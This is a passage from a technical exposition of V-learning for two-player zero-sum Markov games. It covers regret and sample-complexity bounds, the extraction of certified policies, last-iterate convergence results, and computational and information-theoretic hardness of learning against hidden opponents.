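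Over $T$ rounds, a good bandit algorithm has regret on the order of $\sqrt{AT}$ for the max-player and $\sqrt{BT}$ for the min-player, whatever the other player does. The distance from equilibrium is then about $(\sqrt A+\sqrt B)/\sqrt T$. It falls to $\epsilon$ after $(\sqrt A+\sqrt B)^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which is at most $2(A+B)/\epsilon^2$. With 100 actions each and $\epsilon=0.1$, this takes about 40,000 rounds. Estimating each of the 10,000 cells of the payoff matrix to within 0.1 takes about 100 samples per cell, or a million rounds. Jin and colleagues point out that this bandit approach was already known for games without states.

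The comparison depends on noisy payoffs. If each entry of the matrix always gives the same payoff, 10,000 rounds are enough to learn the whole matrix, and for a small enough $\epsilon$ the table needs fewer rounds. In a Markov game, the noise comes from the random next state.

Constants also matter, and the proven bounds show an advantage for A+B over AB only from around 100 actions per player. In the regret bound that Bai and colleagues prove, the main term is about $5\sqrt{AT\iota}$ when all rounds count equally. With 100 actions each, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, that bound requires about 28 million rounds, while standard bounds for sampling every cell equally require about 29 million. With 1,000 actions each, the figures are about 320 million and 3.8 billion.

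### From one matrix to many states

The same addition works for a whole Markov game if we treat each policy as one action. Bai and colleagues note that if both players had small regret against the best policy in hindsight, a uniform mixture of the policies they used would be an approximate equilibrium. But the max-player has $A^{HS}$ deterministic Markov policies, which is $20^{500}$ in the game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions. An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot try them all, and there are reasons to think no fast algorithm can keep this regret small.

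V-learning instead gives each state and step its own small bandit problem. Low regret at a state means only that the player chose well given its current estimates of future value, which may be wrong. The proof therefore also has to show that these estimates improve fast enough.

This argument follows Bai and colleagues, with the step size and bonus of the 2021 version. The max-player keeps an upper estimate $\overline V$ of the Nash value, and the min-player keeps a lower estimate $\underline V$. The proof shows that the Nash value lies between the two estimates and that the gap between them at the initial state shrinks.

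### Writing the value as an average of past targets

Suppose play has reached state $s$ at step $h$ on $t$ earlier occasions. On the $i$-th of them the reward was $r_i$, the next state was $s'_i$ and the learner's value table was $\overline V^i$. Each update mixed the old value with a new target, so substituting the update into itself $t$ times gives

$$\overline V_h(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\big(r_i+\overline V^i_{h+1}(s'_i)+\overline\beta_i\big),\qquad \alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j).$$

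This leaves out the upper limit on $\overline V$, which can only bring the two estimates closer together. The weights $\alpha_t^i$ add up to 1 because the first learning rate is 1. In the X/Y game, where $H=2$, the weights after three visits are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so a reward of 1/2 on the third visit produced a value of 0.30 in the earlier run of V-learning at Y.

As in Nash Q-learning, the random next states cause an error of order $\sqrt{H^3/t}$ in the estimate. This error does not depend on the number of actions, because the learner averages over visits to a state without separating them by action.

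### The regret at one state

The cost depends on the number of actions through the bandit algorithm. The own-action value of $a$ on the $i$-th visit is $g_i(a)=H-\ell_i(a)$, where $\ell_i(a)$ is the average loss defined earlier, computed from the opponent's policy $\nu^i$ and the learner's estimates $\overline V^i$.

The learner's weighted regret compares the policies $\mu^i$ that it used with the best fixed action, giving each visit the weight it has in $\overline V_h(s)$. Jin and colleagues prove that

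$$\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,g_i(a)-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\sum_a\mu^i(a\mid s)\,g_i(a)\ \le\ 10\sqrt{\frac{H^3A\,\iota}{t}} .$$

The bound contains $A$ but not $B$, because the opponent's action affects $g_i$ only through an average.

The size of the bound comes from a trade-off in the step size $\eta_t$. A small step size makes the learner slow to leave the uniform mixture, which costs it about $\alpha_t\log A/\eta_t$. A large one makes it overreact to the noisy loss estimates, which costs about $A\eta_t$. After many visits $\alpha_t$ is close to $H/t$, and the two costs are equal when

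$$\eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{H\log A}{At}} .$$

Each term is then $\sqrt{HA\log A/t}$. This calculation uses losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Returning to the original scale multiplies the result by $H$, which gives the $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$ in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

The 2020 algorithm learns too slowly because it uses a smaller step size, $\eta_t=\sqrt{\log A/(At)}$. The regret from slow learning rises to $H\sqrt{A\log A/t}$, while the regret from noise falls to $\sqrt{A\log A/t}$. The larger term determines the rate, so the scaled regret becomes $\sqrt{H^4A/t}$, and the number of episodes needed grows by a factor of $H$. For $H=10$, and ignoring constants, the two terms add up to 11 units under the old step size and 6.3 under the new one. The old step size therefore needs about three times as many episodes, rather than the ten times the rate suggests.

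### Why the upper estimate stays above the Nash value

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where all values are zero. Assume that $\overline V_{h+1}$ has never been below $V_{h+1}^*$, and write $g_i^*$ for $g_i$ with $V^*$ in place of $\overline V^i$. For a state that play has visited before,

$$V_h^*(s)\ \le\ \max_a\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,g_i^*(a)\ \le\ \max_a\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,g_i(a)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\sum_a\mu^i(a\mid s)\,g_i(a)+\text{regret}\ \le\ \overline V_h(s).$$

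The first inequality holds because the weighted average of the policies $\nu^i$ is a mixture that the min-player could use at $s$, and the max-player's best reply to any mixture earns at least the Nash value. The second holds because replacing $V^*$ with something larger can only raise the sum, and the third is the bandit guarantee. In the last step, $\overline V_h(s)$ contains the rewards and next states that actually occurred, which differ from their expected values by noise of order $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, so the bonuses must cover both this noise and the regret.

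The bonus after $i$ visits is $c\sqrt{H^3A\,\iota/i}$, and the weighted average of the past bonuses is between one and two times the latest bonus. The bonuses therefore cover both errors if the constant $c$ is large enough. An unvisited state still has its starting value, which is the largest possible, so the claim holds there too.

The chain never uses the value of a single cell, whereas the proof for Nash Q-learning needs an upper bound on every one.

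The same argument with the signs reversed shows that $\underline V$ stays below $V^*$. These statements have to hold for every state, step and number of visits at once, which only increases the logarithmic factor $\iota$.

### Passing the gap from step to step

To bound the gap at $s$, write $\underline V_h(s)$ as an average of past targets in the same way and subtract it from $\overline V_h(s)$. Both players visited $s$ on the same occasions, received the same $r_i$, moved to the same $s'_i$ and used the same weights. The rewards cancel, and what remains is

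$$\overline V_h(s)-\underline V_h(s)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\Big(\overline V^i_{h+1}(s'_i)-\underline V^i_{h+1}(s'_i)\Big)+C\sqrt{\frac{H^3(A+B)\,\iota}{t}}$$

for some constant $C$. In words, the gap at a state is at most an average of the gaps that play met at the next step on earlier visits, plus the bonuses of both players. The sum $A+B$ first appears here. One player's bonus is proportional to $\sqrt A$ and the other's to $\sqrt B$, and $\sqrt A+\sqrt B$ is at most $\sqrt{2(A+B)}$.

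The cancellation requires a designer who runs both algorithms on the same trajectories. Against an outside opponent, the learner has no lower estimate to subtract, and the natural alternative is to compare $\overline V$ with the value of the policies being played. Tian and colleagues show that this fails because, when the proof sums over episodes, the weights count each visit's expected reward $1+1/H$ times and nothing removes the surplus. The surplus can reach 1 at every step, or $H$ per episode, which is as large as the whole reward and makes the regret bound useless.

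In self-play, the same counting is harmless because it applies only to the gaps. Let $D_h$ be the gap at the state visited at step $h$, added up over all $K$ episodes. A gap that play meets at step $h+1$ enters the estimate for $s$ on every later visit to $s$, with weights that add up to at most $1+1/H$. So

$$D_h\ \le\ HS+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)D_{h+1}+\text{the bonuses at step }h .$$

The term $HS$ accounts for first visits, since there are at most $S$ states and the gap at a first visit is at most $H$. Applying the inequality from the last step back to the first multiplies the terms by less than 2.72, as in Nash Q-learning.

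### Adding up the visits

Only the bonuses remain. They add up as they did for Nash Q-learning, except that the $K$ visits at each step spread over at most $S$ states instead of $SAB$ cells. The total at one step is on the order of $\sqrt{H^3S(A+B)\,\iota K}$. A state that play rarely reaches keeps a large gap, but it contributes few terms to the sum. Multiplying by the $H$ steps and dividing by $K$ gives an average gap at the initial state on the order of

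$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5S(A+B)\,\iota}{K}} ,$$

which falls to $\epsilon$ after about $H^5S(A+B)\,\iota/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

Comparing the two sums shows exactly where the methods part.

| | Nash Q-learning | V-learning |
|---|---|---|
| What has its own bonus | Each cell $(s,a,b)$ | Each state $s$ |
| Number of these at one step | $SAB$ | $S$ |
| Square of the bonus after $t$ visits | $H^3\iota/t$ | $H^3(A+B)\,\iota/t$ |
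| Episodes needed, without logarithms | $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ |

With 100 actions per player, V-learning's bonus is about 14 times as large as Nash Q-learning's after the same number of visits. But V-learning pools all the visits to a state, while Nash Q-learning divides them among 10,000 action pairs. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of visits, dividing the visits makes Nash Q-learning's errors 100 times as large, which outweighs V-learning's factor of 14. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the error, so Nash Q-learning needs about 50 times as many episodes, which is AB/(A+B) = 10,000/200.

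### The theorems of 2020 and 2021

Bai and colleagues proved a bound of $\tilde O(H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2)$ episodes in 2020. Tian and colleagues then remarked that the bound improves to $\tilde O(H^5S(A+B)/\epsilon^2)$ if both players adopt the larger step size. They describe the improvement as a factor of $\sqrt H$ in regret, which is a factor of $H$ in episodes. Jin and colleagues proved $\tilde O(H^5S\max(A,B)/\epsilon^2)$ in 2021. This is the same rate, because $\max(A,B)$ is at least half of $A+B$ and never exceeds it.

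Both theorems guarantee approximate equilibrium policies, but the argument above covers only the Nash value. The same induction also shows that $\overline V$ bounds what a best-responding max-player could earn against policies that the min-player can build from its past play, so the gap limits how far those policies are from equilibrium.

Jin and colleagues bound the distance from equilibrium by the sum of two terms. One comes from the regret of the players' bandit algorithm, and the other, $\sqrt{H^5S\iota/K}$, comes from the noise in random next states. Only the regret term depends on the number of actions. The theorem also extends to more players with arbitrary payoffs if they look for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This takes $\tilde O(H^5SA/\epsilon^2)$ episodes, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes another factor of $A$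 more episodes, because the bound on swap regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt A$.

In the game with 10 steps, 50 states, 20 actions per player and $\epsilon=0.1$, the 2020 bound is $2\times10^{11}$ episodes, no better than the bound for Nash Q-learning. The 2021 bound is $10^{10}$ episodes, which is still five times the main term for Nash-VI, $2\times10^9$. The powers of $H$ can therefore outweigh the saving from a weaker dependence on the number of actions.

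### Why no method can beat the sum

Some dependence on $A+B$ is unavoidable. If the min-player has only one action in every state, the Markov game is a one-player problem with $A$ actions. Any method that finds equilibria in all Markov games must also solve this problem, so for small $\epsilon$ it needs at least on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, the number the one-player problem requires.

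A simple game shows where the one-player figure comes from. The player begins in a waiting state. At any step in the first half of the episode, it may leave for one of about $S$ rooms, where it takes one of $A$ actions. The action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, and play stays there. The good state pays 1 at every step in the second half of the episode, and nothing else pays anything. One secret combination of leaving step, room and action leads to the good state with the slightly higher probability $1/2+\delta$. (If there are more rooms than actions, reaching a particular room takes a few extra steps, which does not change the rate.)

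Finding the secret combination raises the player's expected total reward by $\delta H/2$, so if $\delta$ is slightly above $2\epsilon/H$, a player that misses it falls more than $\epsilon$ below the best possible value. Telling a probability of $1/2+\delta$ from $1/2$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ trials, or $H^2/\epsilon^2$. There are on the order of $HSA$ combinations and each episode tries only one, so the total is on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

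We can swap the roles, so that the max-player has the single action, and get $H^3SB/\epsilon^2$. A method that handles every game needs the larger of the two, which is at least half of

$$\frac{H^3S(A+B)}{\epsilon^2} .$$

Bai and colleagues compare their results with this lower bound. It applies to both informed and uninformed learners, because observing an opponent who has only one action gives the learner no information. V-learning therefore has the best possible dependence on $S$, $A$, $B$ and $\epsilon$, up to logarithms. Its dependence on $H$ is worse than the lower bound by a factor of $H^2$.

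### The two extra factors of H

Jin and colleagues attribute one of these factors to the learning rate, which also adds a factor of $H$ in Nash Q-learning. Feng and colleagues remove that factor from Nash Q-learning by using fixed reference values. In V-learning, the learning rate also weights the losses that the bandit algorithm receives, so a similar fix would have to reduce the regret as well as the noise.

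The other factor comes from allowing the future reward to vary by $H$ at every step, which Nash-VI avoids with its variance-based bonus. Jin and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that V-learning could avoid this factor with a first-order regret bound. Such a bound grows with the total loss of the best action instead of the number of rounds, so it is smaller when losses are small.

Both factors remain in a one-player problem, where V-learning's bound is $\tilde O(H^5SA/\epsilon^2)$, while Q-learning with variance-based bonuses needs $\tilde O(H^4SA/\epsilon^2)$ and the best methods that estimate transitions need $\tilde O(H^3SA/\epsilon^2)$. V-learning's bound is larger because its adversarial bandit algorithm guards against an opponent even when there is none.

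Li and colleagues' comparison of self-play methods still rates Nash V-learning as optimal in $S$, $A$ and $B$ but behind Nash-VI and ME-Nash-QL in $H$. A related question is open even for one player. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Chen, Chi and colleagues ask whether a method that never estimates transitions can be optimal for problems of every size and still keep its memory advantage. They also describe Q-FTRL, an algorithm that combines optimism with FTRL to avoid the factor $AB$, but it needs a simulator that can sample any state on request. Without a simulator, players in self-play can collect data about a state only by reaching it.

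## How is an equilibrium policy read out of the learning run?

After enough episodes, the upper and lower estimates in V-learning closely bound the Nash value of the game. But the players also need policies, and the ones they are using when learning stops may be poor. Bai and colleagues call this a "significant drawback" of a guarantee about values.

Suppose that the players at state X of the X/Y game take turns switching to a best response. Both start with action 1, and the max-player earns 1. The min-player switches to action 2, and the max-player earns 0. The max-player then switches to action 2 and earns 1, the min-player returns to action 1, and so on. The average reward is 1/2, which is the Nash value, and neither player could have done better with a fixed action. But on every visit, a min-player who knew the max-player's current policy could hold the max-player to 0. V-learning changes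 its policies more gradually, but its guarantee does not rule out such cycles.

In a one-player problem, if the average reward over many episodes is close to the best possible, the policy from a randomly chosen episode is also close to optimal. But in a game, a policy's reward may have been high only because of what the opponent was playing at the time.

For a single matrix game, averaging each player's policies over time fixes this. Over the cycle at X, each player chooses each action half the time, which is the equilibrium. A game with several steps needs more care, because the value of an action at one state depends on how the players act afterwards, which also changed between visits.

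### Replaying earlier visits

Bai and colleagues introduced a procedure for extracting what they call certified policies, and Jin and colleagues use it for V-learning. To play the output policy, a player first draws an episode $k$ uniformly at random from the $K$ past episodes. At each step, the player observes the state $s$ and looks up the $t$ visits to $s$ at that step before episode $k$. It draws the $i$-th visit with probability $\alpha_t^i$, that visit's weight in the value estimate. It then plays the policy it used on that visit, replaces $k$ with that earlier episode, and continues to the next step.

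Suppose a run of the X/Y game lasts six episodes and reaches Y in episodes 2, 3 and 5. On those visits the max-player chose action 1 with probability 0.50, 0.09 and 0.59, as in the earlier numerical example. Let the first draw be episode 6. All five earlier episodes passed through the start state, so the max-player draws one of them and plays the start policy from that episode. If play then moves to Y, the visits the max-player can replay depend on which of the five it drew.

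| Episode drawn at the start state | Probability | Visits to Y before that episode | Probability of action 1 at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/35 | none | any |
| 2 | 3/35 | none | any |
| 3 | 6/35 | episode 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 10/35 | episodes 2 and 3 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 15/35 | episodes 2 and 3 | 0.19 |

In the last two rows, the player replays episode 2 with probability 1/4 and episode 3 with probability 3/4, which gives 0.19. In the first two rows, it has no episode to replay and can take any action, because the estimates at an unvisited state still have their most cautious values.

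The output policy depends on the history of the episode and not only on the current state, because the same draw affects both the action at the start and the policy at Y. Suppose the max-player's start policy favored action 1 in episode 3 and action 2 in episode 5. If the max-player has just played action 1, it is more likely to be continuing from episode 3, in which case it chooses evenly at Y. If it has just played action 2, it is more likely to be continuing from episode 5, in which case it plays action 1 at Y only 19 per cent of the time.

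In a zero-sum game, the two players independently draw which earlier visits to replay. When V-learning is used to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of a general-sum game, the players must share a random seed so that they all replay the same visits. V-learning's certified policy needs only the state, whereas Nash Q-learning's looks up earlier visits to a cell $(s,a,b)$, so a player using it must see the opponent's actions even after learning has ended.

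### Why a best response gains little

Write $\hat\nu^k$ for the min-player's output policy when it continues from episode $k$, and $k_i$ for the episode of the $i$-th visit to $s$. The proof shows that the upper estimate $\overline V_h^k(s)$ limits what any max-player can earn against $\hat\nu^k$:

$$V_h^{\dagger,\hat\nu^k}(s)\ \le\ \max_a\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\sum_b\nu_h^{k_i}(b\mid s)\Big(r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\hat\nu^{k_i}}(s')\Big)\ \le\ \overline V_h^k(s)$$

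In the middle expression, the max-player learns after this step which visit the min-player is replaying. This extra information cannot hurt the max-player, which gives the first inequality.

The second works backwards from the last step. If the claim holds at step $h+1$, then $V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\hat\nu^{k_i}}$ is at most $\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}$, the max-player's value table on the $i$-th visit. Substituting this upper bound turns the sum into the weighted own-action values that the max-player's bandit algorithm faced, and the bonuses cover its regret and the noise. This works because the min-player replays each visit with the same weight that the visit has in the value estimate.

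By the same argument with the signs reversed, the lower estimate bounds from below the value of the max-player's output policy against any min-player. The distance from equilibrium is therefore at most the average of $\overline V_1^k(s_1)-\underline V_1^k(s_1)$ over the $K$ episodes. The first draw is uniform because the proof bounds this average gap, not the gap in any particular episode.

### What the output costs to store

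A player must store its old policies to replay them. Jin and colleagues put the storage on the order of $HSAK$ numbers per player, which grows with the number of episodes $K$. In the game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions per player, the learning run itself needs about 11,000 numbers. The 2021 bound for $\epsilon=0.1$ is $10^{10}$ episodes, so storing the old policies takes about $10^{14}$ numbers. An episode changes the policy at only $H$ states, so a player could save just the changed policies, but that still takes $2\times10^{12}$ numbers.

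### Letting the values only fall

Jin and colleagues remove this cost with a small change called monotonic V-learning. The player keeps the usual running average $\tilde V_h(s)$, but its value estimate may never rise:

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow\min\big\{H+1-h,\ \tilde V_h(s),\ V_h(s)\big\}$$

The min-player applies the same rule to its own rewards, so in terms of the max-player's reward its lower estimate may only rise.

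The change is sound because all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. With high probability, each running average is an upper bound on $V_h^*(s)$, so the smallest of them is too. This can fail with general payoffs. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they both play action 1 and 2 if they both play action 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, but they have different values. If the players spent a long time at the first and then moved to the second, an estimate that could only decrease would stay near 1, which is too low.

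With monotone values, the player also doesn't need to remember which episode it is replaying. In the original proof, each replayed visit needs its own continuation, because the value table from that visit bounds only what a best response can earn against that continuation. If values never rise, the final table is nowhere above any earlier one. A bound that holds with the final table then holds with the table from any past visit, so one continuation works for all of them.

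The output is now an ordinary Markov policy, a weighted average of the policies the player used at each state:

$$\tilde\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{t_2}\alpha_{t_2}^i\,\mu_h^{k_i}(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $t_2$ is the index of the visit at which the min-player's estimate for $s$ last changed. The min-player's output stops at $t_1$, the visit at which the max-player's estimate last changed. Each player has to use the other's index because the min-player's estimate limits how well a min-player can do against the average of the max-player's policies at the time the estimate was set. At Y, if the min-player's estimate last changed on the third visit, the max-player plays action 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.43. If it last changed on the second visit, the probability is 0.19.

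Each output policy has $HSA$ entries, or 10,000 in the example, and the sample complexity is unchanged. However, the players must send each other up to $HS$ indices at the end, or 500 in the example, so the method is no longer fully decentralized. A designer who runs both players can avoid storing the history by keeping a running average of each policy and saving a copy whenever the other player's estimate changes. Players who communicate only at the end must keep their records until then, so they save memory on the final policy but not during learning.

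### Can the play itself settle?

Averaging suits a table of probabilities, but *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions (2026)* points out that averages of neural networks are cumbersome and that an average reveals little about how the players behave during learning. The alternative is last-iterate convergence, in which the players' current policies approach equilibrium. According to *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023), Nash V-learning has no such guarantee.

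Cai and colleagues start with a single matrix and players who see only their own payoffs. Each player runs exponential weights with implicit exploration, and adds $\epsilon_t\ln x(a)$ to the estimated loss of each action $a$. This term lowers the estimated loss most for rarely used actions, which pulls both players towards an even mixture and damps cycles like the one at X. The equilibrium at Y is not even, so the pull distorts play there and $\epsilon_t$ has to shrink. If it shrinks too quickly, the cycles can persist. Cai and colleagues set it to $t^{-1/8}$, which is still 0.1 after 100 million rounds, and prove that the distance from equilibrium falls at the same rate, up to logarithms and a factor of $\sqrt A$.

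For games with states, Cai and colleagues assume that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some finite $L$, whatever stationary policies the players use. The rate is then $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$. This assumption is strong enough that even the small X/Y game, restarted forever, violates it, because play never reaches Y if both players always choose action 1 at the start. Without the assumption, they prove only "path convergence", at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$. Path convergence evaluates the policies only at the states that play visits, and as if both players will follow an equilibrium from the next step on.

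### Smoothed best responses

In another group of methods, as in the decentralized Q-learning of Sayin and colleagues, each player moves gradually towards a smoothed best response to its own-action values. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bound on the number of samples these methods need. The bound is $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)$, which looks as good as V-learning's, but it holds only up to a bias that comes from the smoothing and does not shrink with more data.

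In a matrix game with $A$ actions per player and payoffs between $-1$ and 1, the bias is at most $2\tau\log A$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ reduces the bias but brings back the lack of exploration described earlier. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues mix in uniform play with a weight equal to the temperature. The resulting $\epsilon^{-8}$ bound is for the final policies' expected distance from equilibrium.

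Their theorem assumes that at least one pair of policies makes every state reachable from every other, without play cycling through the states with a fixed period. A restarting X/Y game meets the first condition but not the second, since play returns to the start every second step. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) lists a stricter requirement for the $\epsilon^{-8}$ result, one that must hold for every pair of deterministic policies. The stricter requirement is safer to rely on, because the players explore less as the temperature falls, and they could then very rarely visit a state that only one pair of policies visits often.

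*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) combines smoothed best responses with two value estimates, a fast one that tracks recent payoffs and a slow one that approximates the solution of the whole game. The same rule converges to an approximate equilibrium in both zero-sum and identical-interest games, so a player doesn't need to know which kind it is in.

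### How fast can the current policies improve?

For a single matrix game, the best rates are now known. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, players who see only their own payoffs can bring their average policies within $t^{-1/2}$ of equilibrium, up to constants and logarithms, but their current policies only within $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. *The Harder Path (2026)* gives the $t^{-1/4}$ lower bound. Earlier methods reached $t^{-1/8}$ and then $t^{-1/5}$ for current policies. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games (2025)* obtained the $t^{-1/5}$ rate through a reduction that turns convergence of average policies into convergence of current policies.

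Current policies converge more slowly partly because averaging cancels exploration errors in opposite directions, while a current policy contains its own error in full. Hidden actions slow convergence further, because near a mixed equilibrium such as the one at Y, a player can learn almost nothing about the right proportions from its own payoffs. According to *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions (2026)*, the current policies of players who see each other's actions can converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of actions.

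In October 2026, Zhang extended the $t^{-1/4}$ rate to discounted Markov games with hidden actions, under the same assumption about $L$ as Cai and colleagues. A game with one state is a matrix game, so no method can improve the exponent. Having multiple states makes learning harder because each player learns its mixture at $s$ against value estimates that keep changing, possibly many times between two visits to $s$. Zhang's method holds the estimates fixed until play has visited every state, then moves them by a small, capped amount. A separate moving average tracks the values faster. The regularization, which plays the role of Cai and colleagues' logarithmic term, falls more slowly whenever the value estimates lag.

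| Method | Game | Distance from equilibrium | Samples for a distance of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One matrix | $t^{-1/8}$ | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
| *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* | One matrix | $t^{-1/5}$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
| Cai and colleagues | Markov, bounded travel times | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | $\epsilon^{-(9+\nu)}$ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Markov, connected states | $t^{-1/8}$ | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |
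| Zhang | Markov, bounded travel times | $t^{-1/4}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| V-learning, replayed or averaged policies | Markov, no assumption | $t^{-1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

The table shows only the dependence on accuracy, and the other factors are large. Zhang's bound on the distance is proportional to $A+B$, so the number of samples grows with $(A+B)^4$. It also grows with $L$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^9$. With 20 actions per player, $L=50$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{21}$ samples, compared with $10^{11}$ steps for V-learning in the example game. The two settings are only roughly comparable, but a designer who can replay or average policies has no reason to use this many samples to make play converge.

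*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies the harder case of general payoffs, where the goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players share no randomness while they learn, but to play the learned policy afterwards they use a shared random draw to pick one episode, each equally likely, and play the joint policy from that episode. If each player learns its exact own-action values after every episode, the distance from such an equilibrium after $T$ episodes is on the order of $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, where $H$ is the horizon. With $H = 10$, reaching a distance of $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-10.3}$ episodes. Players who see only their own trajectories face the same exponential dependence on the horizon and also need a reachability assumption. Discounting makes this less severe, because rewards far in the future hardly count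 and a horizon that grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is enough. The guarantee also covers the policies that the players use while learning, and Yorulmaz and colleagues note that V-learning has no regret guarantee of this kind for its training phase.

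## What can a learner guarantee against an opponent whose actions are hidden?

Replaying or averaging old policies helps a designer who runs both players and wants an equilibrium at the end. For a learner that controls only the max-player, rewards count from the first episode, and the opponent can change policy at any time. The learner sees only its own action, the reward and the next state. The guarantee it can achieve depends on the standard it has to meet.

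Bandit theory would suggest external regret, which compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1^k)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1^k)$$

Here $\nu^k$ is the policy the opponent used in episode $k$, so a learner with small external regret must take advantage of a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of $K$ rounds and paper for the second. Always playing paper would have won half the rounds and tied the rest. Playing the equilibrium breaks even on average, so it has no Nash-value regret, but its external regret is $K/2$.

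In a game with a single state, a bandit algorithm such as Exp3 keeps external regret small without seeing the opponent's actions. In a game with several steps, limits on both computation and information make this harder.

### An opponent that hides a parity

Bai and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm with small external regret in every Markov game could also solve learning parity with noise. In this problem, someone picks a secret subset of $n$ positions. Each example consists of $n$ random bits and a label for whether the number of ones in the secret positions is even or odd. A fixed fraction of the labels, less than half, are wrong. The task is to learn to predict the correct labels.

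Bai and colleagues turn this into a Markov game with $H=n+1$ steps and two states, two actions for each player. At each of the first $n$ steps, the min-player's action is the next bit, and the max-player chooses whether to count it. The state records whether the number of ones counted so far is even or odd. At the last step, the min-player's action is the label, and the max-player earns 1 if the label matches the state. (In the printed transition table, the max-player's two actions trade places in the odd state, which renames the actions but doesn't affect the argument.)

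If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a max-player who counts the secret positions earns 0.9 per episode. One who counts any other fixed subset earns 0.5, because the parities of two different subsets of random bits agree half the time. A learner with small external regret must earn close to 0.9 on average, so its policies would predict the labels almost as well as the secret subset does.

The opponent in this game can draw all its bits and the label before an episode starts, so within the episode it follows a Markov policy and never reacts to the learner. Seeing the opponent's actions wouldn't help the learner, because the proof still works if the learner sees all the bits at the start of the episode. Bai and colleagues credit Goran Radanovic and colleagues with the first proof that small external regret is computationally hard to achieve in Markov games.

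The obstacle here is computation rather than information. With 100 bits and 10 per cent noise, about 1,000 episodes are enough to identify the secret subset, since it predicts about 90 per cent of the labels and every other subset predicts about half. Even a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions can collect these data by counting every bit and watching the state change. But finding the subset by trial means checking $2^{100}$ candidates, or about $10^{30}$. For $n$ bits, an algorithm from 2003 takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, only slightly better than exponential time, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). In April 2026, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* still reported a widespread conjecture that the problem is hard, even when only about one label in $\sqrt n$ is wrong.

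### An opponent that hides a combination

Tian and colleagues proved that hidden actions create a worse problem, which unlimited computing power would not solve. Their game resembles a combination lock, with a secret string of bits, one for each step, that stays the same in every episode. Each step after the start has two states, 0 and 1. At every such step in each episode, the opponent picks one of the two at random as the good state, and the learner can't see which.

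In a good state, the right action is the one with the same number as the state if the secret bit for that step is 0, and the other action if the bit is 1. The right action leads to the next good state and the wrong one to the next bad state. From a bad state, both actions lead to the next bad state. Only the last step gives a reward, which is 1 with probability $1/2+\epsilon$ in the good state and $1/2-\epsilon$ in the bad one. The first move puts the learner in a good state half the time, whatever it does. A learner that follows the whole secret therefore gets an average reward of 1/2, and one that gets any bit wrong averages $1/2-\epsilon$.

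Because the opponent draws the good states afresh in every episode, the states the learner sees look like coin flips whatever it does. The only useful signal is the final reward, which depends on whether the learner has guessed the whole secret correctly. A guess with one wrong bit earns the same average reward as a guess with every bit wrong, so the learner can't improve a guess gradually. This is in effect a bandit problem with about $2^H$ arms, one of which has a slightly higher average reward than the others.

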